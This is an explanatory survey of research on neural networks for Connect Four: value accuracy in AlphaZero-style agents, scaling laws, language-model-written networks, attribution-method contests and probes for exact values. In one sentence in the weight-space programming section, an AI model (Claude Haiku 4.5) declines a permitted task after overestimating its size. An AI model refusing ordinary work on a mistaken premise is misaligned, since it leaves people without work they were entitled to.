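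Another test used a plain look-ahead search that relied only on the learned values, without the policy head. Deeper search improved play with both AlphaZero's and AVI's values, but play with AVI's remained clearly better. AlphaZero therefore seems to depend more on its policy head and search to make up for its weaker value estimates.

How well search can make up for inaccurate values depends on the game. Boige and colleagues also generated artificial games with known values, and AVI's estimates were again more accurate. But in long games with only two moves per turn, the greater accuracy made less difference to play, because a tree search can look far ahead when there are few moves to consider.

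Replacing an AlphaZero program's values with AVI's also seems to help in larger games, where exact values aren't available. In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, AVI on its own lost to MiniZero, a separate AlphaZero program that used 200 simulations per move. MiniZero became stronger when it used AVI's values in the same search.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports that its program, QZero, plays Go at a level comparable to AlphaGo after learning first from the results of games and then from its own value estimates. Learning from one's own estimates therefore isn't limited to small games, though nobody can check how close QZero's values are to the exact ones.

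### Does a larger network have more accurate values?

Earlier work had mostly measured how network size affects playing strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four with between 4 and 256 units per hidden layer. They used 300 simulations per move and six seeds for each setting. If agents i and j have Nᵢ and Nⱼ parameters and enough training, the expected score of agent i is

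E = 1 / (1 + (Nⱼ / Nᵢ)^0.88)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With twice as many parameters as its opponent, an agent should therefore score about 65%, and with ten times as many, about 88%. Neumann and Gros found similar power laws for training compute:

| Relationship | Exponent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and network size | 0.88 | Twice the parameters gives a 65% score |
| Strength and training compute, with the best network size | 0.55 | Twice the compute gives a 59% score |
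| Best network size and training compute | 0.62 | Ten times the compute calls for about four times the parameters |

The trend in strength continued until the agents were within ten Elo points of a perfect solver, which corresponds to a score of nearly 49% against it.

These agents did not learn near-exact position values. Neumann and Gros also tested the networks on positions from random games, labelled with Pons's solver. The value head's squared error changed very little with network size, first falling slightly and then rising. The policy head improved with size, but its choices were still far from the solver's. They concluded that error on such a test set is a poor predictor of playing strength.

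Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, later tested Connect Four networks from the same experiment on positions from the agents' training games. This time, the larger networks were significantly closer to the exact values.

Both studies measured error against exact values, but on different positions. The contrast suggests that larger networks mainly improve on the kinds of positions they meet in training. An agent can play almost perfectly from the empty board while its value head is unreliable on other positions, because games between strong players reach only a small fraction of the possible positions. The 406 openings used by Boige and colleagues are a broader test because they force the agent to continue from positions it might never choose.

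### Frequent positions have the smallest errors

The 2024 study also examined how the error depends on how often a position occurs. When positions from self-play are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With α = 1, the 1,000th most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one.

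The pattern follows largely from the way games branch. Suppose players choose at random among seven moves at every turn, and different move orders never lead to the same position. Each of the seven positions after one ply then appears in one game out of seven, and each of the 49 positions after two plies appears in one out of 49. Each further ply has seven times as many positions, each one-seventh as frequent, so a position's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is its frequency rank. Random games of Connect Four also follow a power law, so the pattern doesn't depend on skilful play.

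The networks' error increased steadily as positions became rarer, whether measured against the results of the training games or against exact values. This is surprising because common positions usually come early in the game and are the hardest to solve. Rarer positions tend to be closer to the end, and a conventional solver needs exponentially less time to solve them.

In this sense, the networks get common opening positions right first. For Connect Four, however, Neumann and Gros compared trained networks of different sizes and didn't track any single network's accuracy on these positions during training. The result therefore shows which positions a network with limited capacity fits best, but not necessarily the order in which it learns them.

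Frequency is also hard to separate from stage of the game, because common positions in Connect Four are nearly always early ones. The two are easier to separate in Oware, a game in which players move and capture seeds, because many games end in the same nearly empty positions. Where these endings began to dominate the frequency ranking, the value error of most networks rose sharply, even though the positions were still common and easy to solve, so frequency can't be the only factor. The largest networks predicted the endings better but the openings worse, and they played worse overall.

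### Can frequency explain the scaling laws?

Neumann and Gros connect frequency with network size using a model from research on language models. Under its assumptions, a network learns separate tasks in order of frequency, and each task takes up the same capacity. A network twice as large can learn twice as many tasks, but the additional ones are rarer and therefore less useful, which produces a power law.

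The model only partly fits Connect Four. It predicts a sudden jump in error where the network runs out of capacity, but the measured error rises smoothly. Its formula also predicts improvement with size only if α is greater than 1, but most measured values are below that. Neumann and Gros point out that positions aren't independent tasks, because what a network learns about one position often applies to others.

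The better evidence comes from an experiment that varied the temperature of trained agents, which controls how randomly they choose moves. At low temperatures, the agents often repeated the same popular games and reached rarer positions less often. The exponents for position frequency and network size changed together, although the probability of choosing an optimal move in a given position stayed the same. The measured benefit of a larger network therefore depends partly on which positions the test games reach.

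### How much comes from the network and how much from search?

AlphaZero's network can play reasonably well without search. In the AlphaZero.jl tutorial, an agent that used only the policy head became significantly stronger than a conventional program that looked five plies ahead.

A student project titled *AlphaZero* used the same library to remove one component at a time. Each version played 100 games against Pons's solver, half of them as first player. Since the solver never loses when it moves first, only the other 50 games could be won:

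| Version | Wins in 50 games as first player |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 50 |
| Smaller network, with search | 45 |
| Policy head without search | 21 |
| Search with random playouts instead of the value head | 0 |

Without search, the agent won less than half as many games. But search did not help against the solver when position values came from playing out games with random moves, even though the policy head was unchanged. Reducing the network from 1.67 million parameters to 93,000 had a much smaller effect. These results are weak evidence because they come from one trained network of each size, and every game started from the empty board.

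The project also tested an earlier version of the network with different numbers of simulations, against a tree search that used 1,000 random playouts per move. The network won about 46% of its games without search, none with two simulations, 57% with four and 93% with 64, so a very small search can apparently be worse than no search. The exact percentages are uncertain because each search setting had only 30 games.

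More search can also make up for some of the disadvantage of a small network. In their 2022 study, Neumann and Gros gave trained agents equal computing time per move, which allowed the smallest networks to run up to about 100 times as many simulations as the largest. Up to a certain size, which depended on the time available, larger networks still won, but by less than when every agent had 300 simulations. Beyond that size, larger networks no longer reliably won.

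Near the end of a game, search can reach finished positions and use their true results to correct a poor estimate from the value head. In the opening, the end is usually too far away, so search has to rely on the network. The value head is most accurate on common openings, where it is needed most, but it is less reliable on unusual ones, where search can't help much either. This may be why the AlphaZero.jl agent still had trouble with difficult openings.

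How much of an agent's strength comes from search depends on how its network was trained. A standard AlphaZero agent needs search to play at its best, partly because its value estimates are inaccurate. AVI almost matched it in Connect Four by looking only one move ahead, so more accurate value estimates can replace most of the benefit of a 512-simulation search. An AlphaZero agent may find the right move even when its value head evaluates the position incorrectly.

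## A hand-written network that plays a small version exactly

A network can play a small version of Connect Four perfectly without search or training. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write every weight of such a network, a practice called weight-space programming. The study covers ten networks for different games, including two for Connect Four.

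The small version has four columns and five rows, and a player needs only three in a row to win. It has 195,472 reachable positions, of which 104,399 are unfinished, and the first player wins with perfect play. The smaller board reduces the number of positions, and so does the shorter winning line, because games end sooner. Böck counted 1,706,255 positions on a board of the same size when a win takes four in a row.

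The network has 40 inputs, two for each square, which show whether either player has a disc there. It outputs a score for each column and plays in the column with the highest score.

### How a gate finds a winning move

In the position below, the first player (X) is to move and can win with c3, which completes a3-c3. The second player threatens to win on c3 or d2.

```
5  .  .  .  .
4  O  .  .  .
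3  X  X  .  .
2  X  O  O  .
1  O  X  X  O
   a  b  c  d
```

The network looks for patterns like this with gates built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If k conditions each have the value 1 when true and 0 when false, then

ReLU(sum of the conditions − (k − 1))

is 1 when all of them are true and 0 otherwise.

For c3 to complete a3-c3, four conditions must hold. The player to move must have a3 and b3, c2 must be full, and c3 must be empty. In the diagram all four are true, so the gate gives ReLU(4 − 3) = 1. If c2 were empty, the disc would fall past c3, and the gate would give ReLU(3 − 3) = 0.

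A disc on c3 could complete any of seven lines, so a full check needs seven such gates. The network can combine them into one signal that is 1 if at least one gate is on. Gates for blocking moves work the same way with the opponent's discs. Another tactic is to avoid moves that let the opponent win on the square above. This is the rule against playing beneath an opposing threat, applied one move ahead.

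The network then adds up a score for each column. Each tactic's weight is at least a hundred times the next one's, so a lower-priority tactic can never outweigh a higher-priority one. With illustrative weights of 10,000 for a win and 100 for a block, c3 scores 10,100 because it both wins and blocks, and d2 scores 100. Small bonuses for good squares break ties, and a large penalty rules out full columns.

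### The table of exceptions

These rules miss some good moves. After 1. b1 b2, for example, neither player has an immediate win to take or block, but the first player can win with c1, which threatens both a1 and d1. The network has no rule for finding such double threats. If its other rules choose a move that gives up a win or a draw, the position needs an entry in a table of exceptions.

Each entry is a gate that recognises one position. Its weights are +1 for the inputs that should be 1 and −1 for those that should be 0. For a position with ten discs, the total is 10 when the board matches, and every input that differs lowers it by 1. Subtracting 9 and applying ReLU therefore gives 1 for that position and 0 for all others. The gate then adds a bonus to the correct column, large enough to override the tactical rules.

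The small network needs 751 exceptions, about 7.2 per thousand unfinished positions. If each exception uses a gate with 40 weights and a constant, the gates account for 30,791 of the network's 62,363 parameters, or about half. Storing all 104,399 positions this way would take about 4.3 million parameters, so the tactical rules save a lot of space.

The rules alone pick a correct move in 99.28% of positions, but this figure overstates how well they play because any legal move counts as correct in a lost position.

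Garrido Merchán checked the finished network against a separately written solver. The network achieved the exact value from every unfinished position, whatever legal replies the opponent made. The check took about 100 seconds.

The phrase "from the rules" needs some qualification, because Claude Sonnet 5 could run code, solve the whole game and add an exception wherever its rules disagreed with the solution. The paper's definition of weight-space programming allows this but forbids using the network's behaviour to revise its weights. The difference is small here, since finding the exceptions requires comparing the moves its rules produce with the correct ones.

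A separate test on a four-by-four board comes closer to measuring what a model can write by reasoning alone. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote two networks, each in a single attempt and without running code. They chose a correct move in 98.69% and 98.71% of the 23,930 unfinished positions.

Other models with access to code also produced exact networks for the larger of these boards. Claude Opus 5's network needed 751 exceptions too, probably because its rules made mostly the same choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to try after estimating that the game had about 100 million positions.

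### The standard board

For the standard board, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a network with 251,477 parameters. It has three tactical rules and a preference for the central columns, but no exceptions. It won 99.8% of its games against random play when moving first and 99.5% when moving second.

According to the paper's abstract, an opponent with the same evaluation and two plies of search beats the network in every game. But in the experiment on standard Connect Four, the opponent looked four plies ahead and used a separately written evaluation. It won all 800 games, but its evaluation may also have been better, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of search. Some of the games may have been repeats, because the network always makes the same move in the same position.

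Some hand-written networks did better. One by Claude Opus 5 won about 33% of its games against a two-ply search and 27% against a four-ply search. A second network by Claude Sonnet 5 won 21% of its games moving first and 12% moving second against a six-ply search. The attempts used different opponents, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

The small-board network plays perfectly without search, and the trained policy head in the student project beat a perfect solver in some games without it. These results count against Garrido Merchán's explanation that the losses come from a lack of search. The difficulty seems to be finding rules that are good enough, or storing enough exceptions to correct them.

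The paper accepts a similar point about chess endgames. Hand-written rules usually failed to force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. When Claude Opus 5 instead put the solved endgame into a network's weights, the network won from every position.

Garrido Merchán treats the standard board as too large to check exhaustively, but a solver could still grade a sample of the network's moves, as one did for the self-play agents.

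### Does exact play require a larger circuit on a larger board?

The 62,363 parameters are enough for exact play on the small board, but a smaller network might also work. Better rules would need fewer exceptions.

One obvious gap is that none of the tactics Garrido Merchán describes for Connect Four counts odd and even squares. A network of this kind can do such counting. For two inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1,

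ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Repeating this step gives the parity of any number of inputs. Rules like VICTOR's Claimeven might therefore replace some of the exceptions, though it's unclear how many.

Edelkamp and Kissmann's proof of exponential growth concerns decision diagrams, so it doesn't settle the question for a neural network, which can check each line with a separate gate. There are only 34 lines on the small board and 69 on the standard one. The number of exceptions is a greater concern. At the same rate per position, the standard board would need tens of billions of them. The rate could be higher, since a larger board leaves more room for plans that simple tactics miss, or lower with better rules. Garrido Merchán proves that the table must grow for Wythoff's game, but doesn't prove this for Connect Four.

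A program that only has to win from the empty board needs far less information. WeakC4, the weak solution by 2swap, guarantees the first player's win on the standard board with about 150 kilobytes of data and no search during play, according to Random Chaos. Even the small-board network takes up about 250 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter.

### What follows for trained networks

A trained network could in principle play a small board perfectly without search, but perfect moves would not show that it represents each position's exact value. The hand-written network, for example, gives a forced block a high score whether the position is won, drawn or lost. One could find the position's value by letting the network play both sides to the end, but no single activation has to contain it. Perfect moves also don't show that a network counts odd and even threats, since simple tactics and memorised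 exceptions can produce the same moves.

Training may also fail to find a solution that exists. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, asked language models to write networks for 20 unpublished games. When the models could design the networks themselves, the four main models' networks solved 68% to 90% of test episodes. Lehmann then trained the best model's designs from fresh starting weights, and they solved 1%, although longer training might have done better. Lehmann also cites earlier work on Conway's Game of Life, which found that a very small network can run the game exactly but networks of this size rarely learn to.

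### Testing probes on a network with known contents

It is hard to tell whether a probe of a trained network is right, because nobody knows in advance what the network represents. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes for linguistic properties worked about equally well whether or not the network's task required the property. One can read a hand-written network's conditions directly from its weights, so it could be used to check a probe, though Garrido Merchán did not try this.

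One could train a probe on the gates' activations to predict whether the player to move can win immediately. The network computes this, so a good probe should predict it accurately. A second probe could be trained to predict something no gate computes, such as whether the first player has an odd threat. It might still be fairly accurate, because the gates for blocks and bad moves contain some information about threats. The raw board does too, so a probe trained on the 40 inputs would be the baseline.

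The exceptions would allow a test for memorisation. Each of their gates is on in only one position, so a linear probe could learn any label for the 751 positions if they were in its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed detecting probes that learn arbitrary labels by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of only five percentage points.

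In the original control tasks, each word has the same random label wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels and apply them to new sentences. A Connect Four version could assign a random label to each possible arrangement of discs in the b column. If a probe predicted these labels well on new positions, its success at predicting a real property would be weaker evidence that the network had computed that property.

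Researchers could also test interventions, because the weights determine exactly what should happen. In the diagram above, switching off the signal for a win on c3 would cut that move's score from 10,100 to 100, the same as d2's. The network would still play c3 because of a small bonus for central columns, so a researcher who checked only the chosen move would wrongly conclude that the signal had no effect.

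Researchers have run similar tests on other networks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four transformers built with this compiler to test a method for finding the components that carry out a task. The method ranked every correct component above every incorrect one.

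Hand-written networks may be unusually easy to interpret, however. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studied one that GPT-6 Astra had written for the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a trained network used nearly all of its weights. Two language models independently translated the hand-written network into code that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Goworek and colleagues consider such networks useful for testing interpretability methods, but say their relevance to ordinary trained networks is not yet established.

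*InterpBench* (2024) tries to narrow this gap with transformers that contain a known circuit but have weights and activations similar to those of trained transformers. A Connect Four network of this kind would be a harder test for a probe than one whose gates are either on or off.

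## Attribution methods tested by making them play

An attribution method scores each part of a network's input by how much it mattered to the output. For a Connect Four network, the scores usually form a heatmap of the board. If the network plays e1, the brightest squares should hold the discs that led to this choice. A reliable map would help explain why a network plays a move, but it's hard to tell whether a map is right.

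Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, compared attribution methods through games of Connect Four. Each method picked the discs whose colours a network could see, and the networks then played each other.

### Why hiding part of a board is a problem

Many attribution methods depend on how a network's output changes when part of the input is altered or missing. In Connect Four, one could delete a disc and check whether the network plays the same move. But deleting a disc may leave another one floating, and it always makes the disc counts inconsistent with whose turn it is. Such boards never occur in training, so the network's output on them may not mean anything.

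Image models have the same problem. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a method that looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network's answer at "bird" when random values replace the rest. In one photograph, the selected pixels outlined a bird's head that wasn't in the original, so the method had found a shape that triggers the answer rather than the part of the photograph that mattered.

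Unfamiliar inputs also make explanations easy to manipulate. Someone can hide a bias from the attribution method by building a model that behaves normally on real data but differently on the altered inputs.

In theory, one could average the network's output over every complete input that matches the visible part, weighted by how likely each one is. For photographs, nobody knows these probabilities.

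### Agents trained on hidden colours

Wäldchen and colleagues instead trained networks on partly hidden boards. Each network's input has three grids, one for each player's discs and one for the empty squares. To hide a disc's colour, the program sets that disc's square to 0 in the first two grids. The third grid still marks the square as occupied, so the network can work out which moves are legal.

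The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which directly raises the probability of moves that led to better results. They used no tree search, so the explanations concern the network alone. At every turn, the program hid the colours of a random share of the discs, up to a fixed maximum.

| Agent | Largest share hidden in training | Win rate against MCTS with 1,000 simulations | Win rate against MCTS with 2,000 simulations | Moves matching the solver's game |
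|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI | None | 94% | 91% | 39 of 41 |
| PI-50 | Half | 66% | 50% | 39 of 41 |
| PI-100 | All | 47% | 33% | 29 of 41 |

These results are for boards with every colour visible. For the last column, Wäldchen and colleagues counted how often each agent's top-rated move matched the move Pons's solver played in a single game against itself. One game is a weak test. Razlighi and colleagues later tested their image generators on 2,000 positions, leaving out those where every move has the same value and accepting any move that tied for best.

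The agents also played against the solver with different shares of the colours hidden. They never won, so the measure was how long they lasted. Random play lasted 12 plies on average. PI-50 generally lasted longer the more colours it could see, and it also won more often against other opponents. This relationship makes the contest possible, because a better choice of visible discs should lead to better play.

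### Characteristic functions and the Shapley value

A characteristic function assigns a number to every subset of a group. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the number represents what the members of that subset can achieve together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties together have a majority and get the value 1, while a single party gets 0, so all three have the same voting power despite their different sizes.

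In Connect Four, the group consists of the discs on the board. If a* is the move that the network rates highest on the full board, then

ν(S) = the probability of a* when the network sees only the colours of the discs in S

The Shapley value divides the credit for the final probability among the discs. Suppose the program reveals the colours one at a time, and each disc gets credit for the change in probability when its colour appears. A disc's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

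φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ν(B ∪ {i}) − ν(B)]

Here n is the number of discs, the sum runs over all n! orders, and B is the set of discs revealed before disc i. (The first formula in the 2022 paper, which sums over subsets instead, omits a division by n. Wäldchen and colleagues used the correct version above for their calculations.)

In the position below, the first player (X) can win with e1. The upper rows are empty.

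```
2  .  O  O  .  .  .  .
1  O  X  X  X  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

To keep the example small, only the colours of b1, c1 and d1 can be revealed, and the others stay hidden. Suppose the network gives e1 these probabilities:

| Visible colours | Probability of e1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| b1 | 0.2 |
| c1 | 0.3 |
| d1 | 0.3 |
| b1 and c1 | 0.4 |
| b1 and d1 | 0.4 |
| c1 and d1 | 0.7 |
| b1, c1 and d1 | 0.9 |

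If b1 comes first, the probability stays at 0.2, so b1 gets no credit. Revealing c1 next raises it to 0.4, and d1 then raises it to 0.9. The six possible orders give:

| Order | Credit for b1 | Credit for c1 | Credit for d1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1, c1, d1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b1, d1, c1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| c1, b1, d1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| c1, d1, b1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| d1, b1, c1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
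| d1, c1, b1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.1** | **0.3** | **0.3** |

The averages add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9, a property called efficiency. Symmetry requires that c1 and d1 get equal credit, because they make the same difference whichever other discs are visible. A disc that never changes the probability gets 0, and adding two characteristic functions adds their Shapley values. The Shapley value is the only way of assigning credit that has all four properties.

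It also shows why testing one disc at a time can mislead, since revealing b1 has no effect on its own but adds 0.2 once the other two colours are visible.

Twenty discs can be ordered in over two quintillion ways, so Wäldchen and colleagues averaged over about 26,500 random orders for each position. PI-50 was never trained on boards with more than half the colours hidden, so for this agent they used only orders in which at least half the discs come before the one being scored. These partial Shapley values keep the other properties but no longer have to add up to the total change.

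### Finding the discs in a winning line

When a network completes a line of four, the three discs already in that line are an obvious reason for the move. Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 such positions from games PI-50 played against itself, using only positions where the network gave the winning move a probability of at least 90%. They checked how many of each method's three top-rated discs belonged to a winning line.

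Partial Shapley values found at least two of the three discs in at least 75% of the positions, but several faster methods with less theory behind them did much better. The Shapley values got worse when they used orders that started from a completely hidden board, even for PI-100, which had trained on such boards.

The likely reason is that training with hidden colours exposes a network to boards where little is visible but doesn't guarantee a meaningful output for them. PI-100's move probabilities were often essentially random when most colours were hidden, and the Shapley value averages over such boards. Wäldchen and colleagues suggested training a value function instead, since an estimate such as a 50% chance of winning still makes sense when almost nothing is visible.

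### The contest

Each side had a masker and a player. The masker received the whole board and used an attribution method to explain PI-50's preferred move. It then revealed the colours of the highest-scoring half of the discs, rounded up. The player was PI-50 itself, but it received only this partial board and drew its move at random from its output probabilities. The other side then did the same with a different attribution method. Because all the players used the same network, the sides differed systematically only in which discs they revealed.

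Seven methods took part:

- **Gradient** measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each input.
- **SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the board.
- **GuidedBackprop**, **LRP** and **DeepTaylor** pass scores backwards from the output through the layers, each using different rules.
- **DeepShap** also works backwards, but compares the activations with a baseline to approximate Shapley values.
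- **FW**, named after the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm, searches for a small set of discs that preserves the probability of the network's move.

The two controls were Random, which revealed a random half of the discs, and Input, which revealed all of them. Shapley sampling didn't take part. Each pair played 1,000 games, 36,000 in all, with a draw counting as half a win. The averages below come from the full results table in the conference slides by Wäldchen and colleagues.

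| Method | Average score against the other eight | Score against Input | Score against Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80% | – | 94% |
| GuidedBackprop | 59% | 25% | 86% |
| FW | 58% | 29% | 85% |
| DeepShap | 58% | 26% | 87% |
| Gradient | 50% | 22% | 82% |
| DeepTaylor | 50% | 23% | 81% |
| LRP | 47% | 17% | 81% |
| SmoothGrad | 31% | 11% | 68% |
| Random | 17% | 7% | – |

GuidedBackprop, FW and DeepShap were practically tied, with scores between 49.6% and 50.4% against each other. They scored 57% to 62% against Gradient, DeepTaylor and LRP. The standard deviations for individual pairings were between one and three percentage points, so the gap between the two groups is probably real for this network, though another network might produce a different ranking. Illegal moves occurred in up to 6% of games in some pairings, which could have affected the closer results.

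### Useful discs and the network's own reasons

The contest measures how well PI-50 plays when given only the discs a method selects. In one published example, PI-50 blocked an opposing threat when given the whole board. When given only the half that LRP selected, which left out information needed for the block, it played elsewhere and let the opponent win.

But a selection of discs can help the player win without reflecting the network's reasoning. A masker could ignore the network, use a solver to find the best move and reveal the discs that make this move look attractive. It might win more games than any method in the table. If the network plays a bad move for a bad reason, a method that identifies the reason will probably lead the player to repeat the mistake. Counting how often the player repeats the network's full-board move would avoid rewarding better moves, though it still wouldn't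 show that the reason was the same.

FW beat Gradient and LRP in the contest, with about 60% of the points, but did worse than both at finding the discs in a winning line. It often selected discs that led to the right move for a different reason. These discs could be closer to the network's actual reason, since the rules determine why a move wins but not how the network recognises it. A hand-written network, whose reasons are known, would allow a stricter check.

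The masker has access to the network's preferred move, so its choice of which colours to hide could also steer the player towards that move. PI-50 had trained on boards with up to half the colours hidden, but those were always chosen at random.

The contest ignored all scores on empty squares, which is its most important omission for Connect Four strategy. A threat is an empty square, so a method that correctly highlighted b3 as the deciding square would have got no credit for it. At best, the method could reveal the discs that create the threat. The winning-line test doesn't fill this gap because it covers only immediate wins. The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether a network represents odd and even threats, and testing that requires probes and interventions.

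### What has held up since 2022

Researchers don't seem to have repeated the contest in 2025 or 2026, so it's unknown whether the ranking holds for other Connect Four networks, including those trained with AlphaZero. PI-50 was also weaker than FI, the agent trained on full boards, so an explanation of PI-50 may not apply to a stronger network that never trained on hidden colours.

The criticism of hidden inputs has held up better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites evidence that replacing parts of an image with a fixed value can distort tests of attribution methods. Maier, Bayer and Krauss argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) that an attribution map for a complex network can look convincing and still be wrong, because nobody knows the network's true mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a program that attribution methods can analyse,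 with every step known, but they haven't yet used it to rank the methods.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) estimates each piece's contribution by removing pieces from the board, which can again produce unusual positions. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) is closer to the Connect Four contest because it hides the move in a language model's written explanation and tests whether the move can be recovered from the rest. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests whether the ideas in an explanation also apply to new positions, but states that this doesn't measure whether they match the engine's internal reasoning.

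Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid two weaknesses of the 2022 approach by leaving the original agent unchanged and training a second network to predict its move probabilities from partial information. Suppose two equally likely boards look the same once some colours are hidden, and the agent plays e1 with probability 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Training on squared error again favours the average, 0.5, as the theory requires. The target is also well defined when nothing is visible.

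Beechey and Şimşek tested this on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind, not on Connect Four. In a version with only 53 states, they could calculate the exact Shapley values, and their estimates came close. Training also converged on a version with 36 input features and at least 280 billion states, but they couldn't check those results against exact values. Connect Four has 42 squares and about 16 times as many positions. A solver wouldn't make that check possible, because it gives the exact value of a position, not the exact contribution of each disc to a network's choice.

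## Looking for exact values inside a trained network

Attribution methods explain a network's moves, but a probe is needed to test whether its activations encode a position's exact value. No published study appears to have trained such a probe on a Connect Four network with solver values as labels. A few projects come close, and earlier work on chess provides most of the method.

### The closest published work

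The closest work is a hackathon project by Amir Sarid, Bary Levy and four colleagues, which *Results from the interpretability hackathon* summarises. The team, which published its work as Mentaleap, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Connect Four, chosen because Allis had solved the game with a knowledge-based approach. They then searched for human concepts rather than exact values, using TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the activations separating examples of a concept from other positions. They report detecting both simple and complex concepts, and that this helped them play better against the agent. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the entries, liked the idea but thought the team hadn't made much progress.

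Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, studied 4-in-a-row, a related game on a grid of 36 squares. They also probed for board features rather than values. They tested their agent on 92 puzzles in which the player to move can force a win within five moves. It failed to find the win in 45% of them, even though the best agents were stronger than the best human player. The exact value of every puzzle is +1, so they could have used a probe to test whether the activations distinguished these positions from similar ones without a forced win, but they didn't.

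*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* describes probes for value in agents trained with PPO. It doesn't measure how well the probes matched the true rewards or the agents' own value estimates, so it's hard to tell what the probes found. In Connect Four, a solver would provide exact values to compare the probes with.

### The model from chess

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's chess network for many human concepts. One was the total score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block ends in 16,384 activations. For each block, and for many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe by minimising

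average of (w·h + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here h is the list of activations, c is the Stockfish score, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. The λ term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, which limits how much the probe can compute by itself. The probes were trained on 100,000 different positions from human games, with another 30,000 for choosing λ and 30,000 for the final test.

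McGrath and colleagues measured success with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average score. After 64,000 training steps, r² for the Stockfish score was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards, so the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of the variance in the scores. Early in training, r² was very low. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and on random targets.

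They then looked at the positions with the largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search resolves them, so the error may reflect a difference between the two programs rather than a failure of the probe. This ambiguity wouldn't arise in Connect Four because the solver's labels are correct.

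Other limits would carry over to Connect Four. Probe accuracy for some concepts peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply, so probing only the last layer would miss them. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept. No r² threshold establishes that a network represents a concept.

Later work has repeated and extended the method. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* reports similar results for open-source chess models. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested concept probes on Chess960, a variant whose shuffled starting positions make memorised openings useless. Their accuracy dropped significantly, which is a good reason to test Connect Four probes on positions that self-play rarely reaches.

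Other researchers have gone beyond correlation. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Karvonen showed in 2024 that a network trained only on lists of chess moves represents the board and uses that representation in its computations. In the same year, Jenner and colleagues found that the network of the chess engine Leela had learned to look ahead.

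### The experiment, step by step

Boige and colleagues' agents would be convenient to probe because the code is public and training takes between three hours and two days on one graphics card, depending on the search budget. Neumann and Gros have also released the weights of their Connect Four networks, so a first test wouldn't require any training. The steps below use Boige and colleagues' network and the sample sizes from the chess study.

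1. Sample 160,000 unfinished positions, spread evenly over the plies, and label each with its exact value and solver score for the player to move. Pons's solver takes less than 0.1 seconds for most positions, so this should take a few hours on one processor.
2. Use 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for choosing the probe's settings and 30,000 for testing, with each position and its mirror image in the same group.
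3. Run the network on every position and record the 256 activations after each of its four blocks. This network evaluates both the board and its mirror image and averages the outputs, so it makes sense to average the two sets of activations as well.
4. Fit two linear probes to each block, one that classifies positions as won, drawn or lost and one that predicts the solver score.
5. Test both probes separately at each ply, and average the classifier's accuracy over the three classes so that the common wins don't dominate.

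The classifier computes a total for each class c and turns the totals into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ exp(w_k·h + b_k)

The sum runs over the three classes. With 256 activations, this takes 3 × 257 = 771 weights and constants, while the regression needs only 257.

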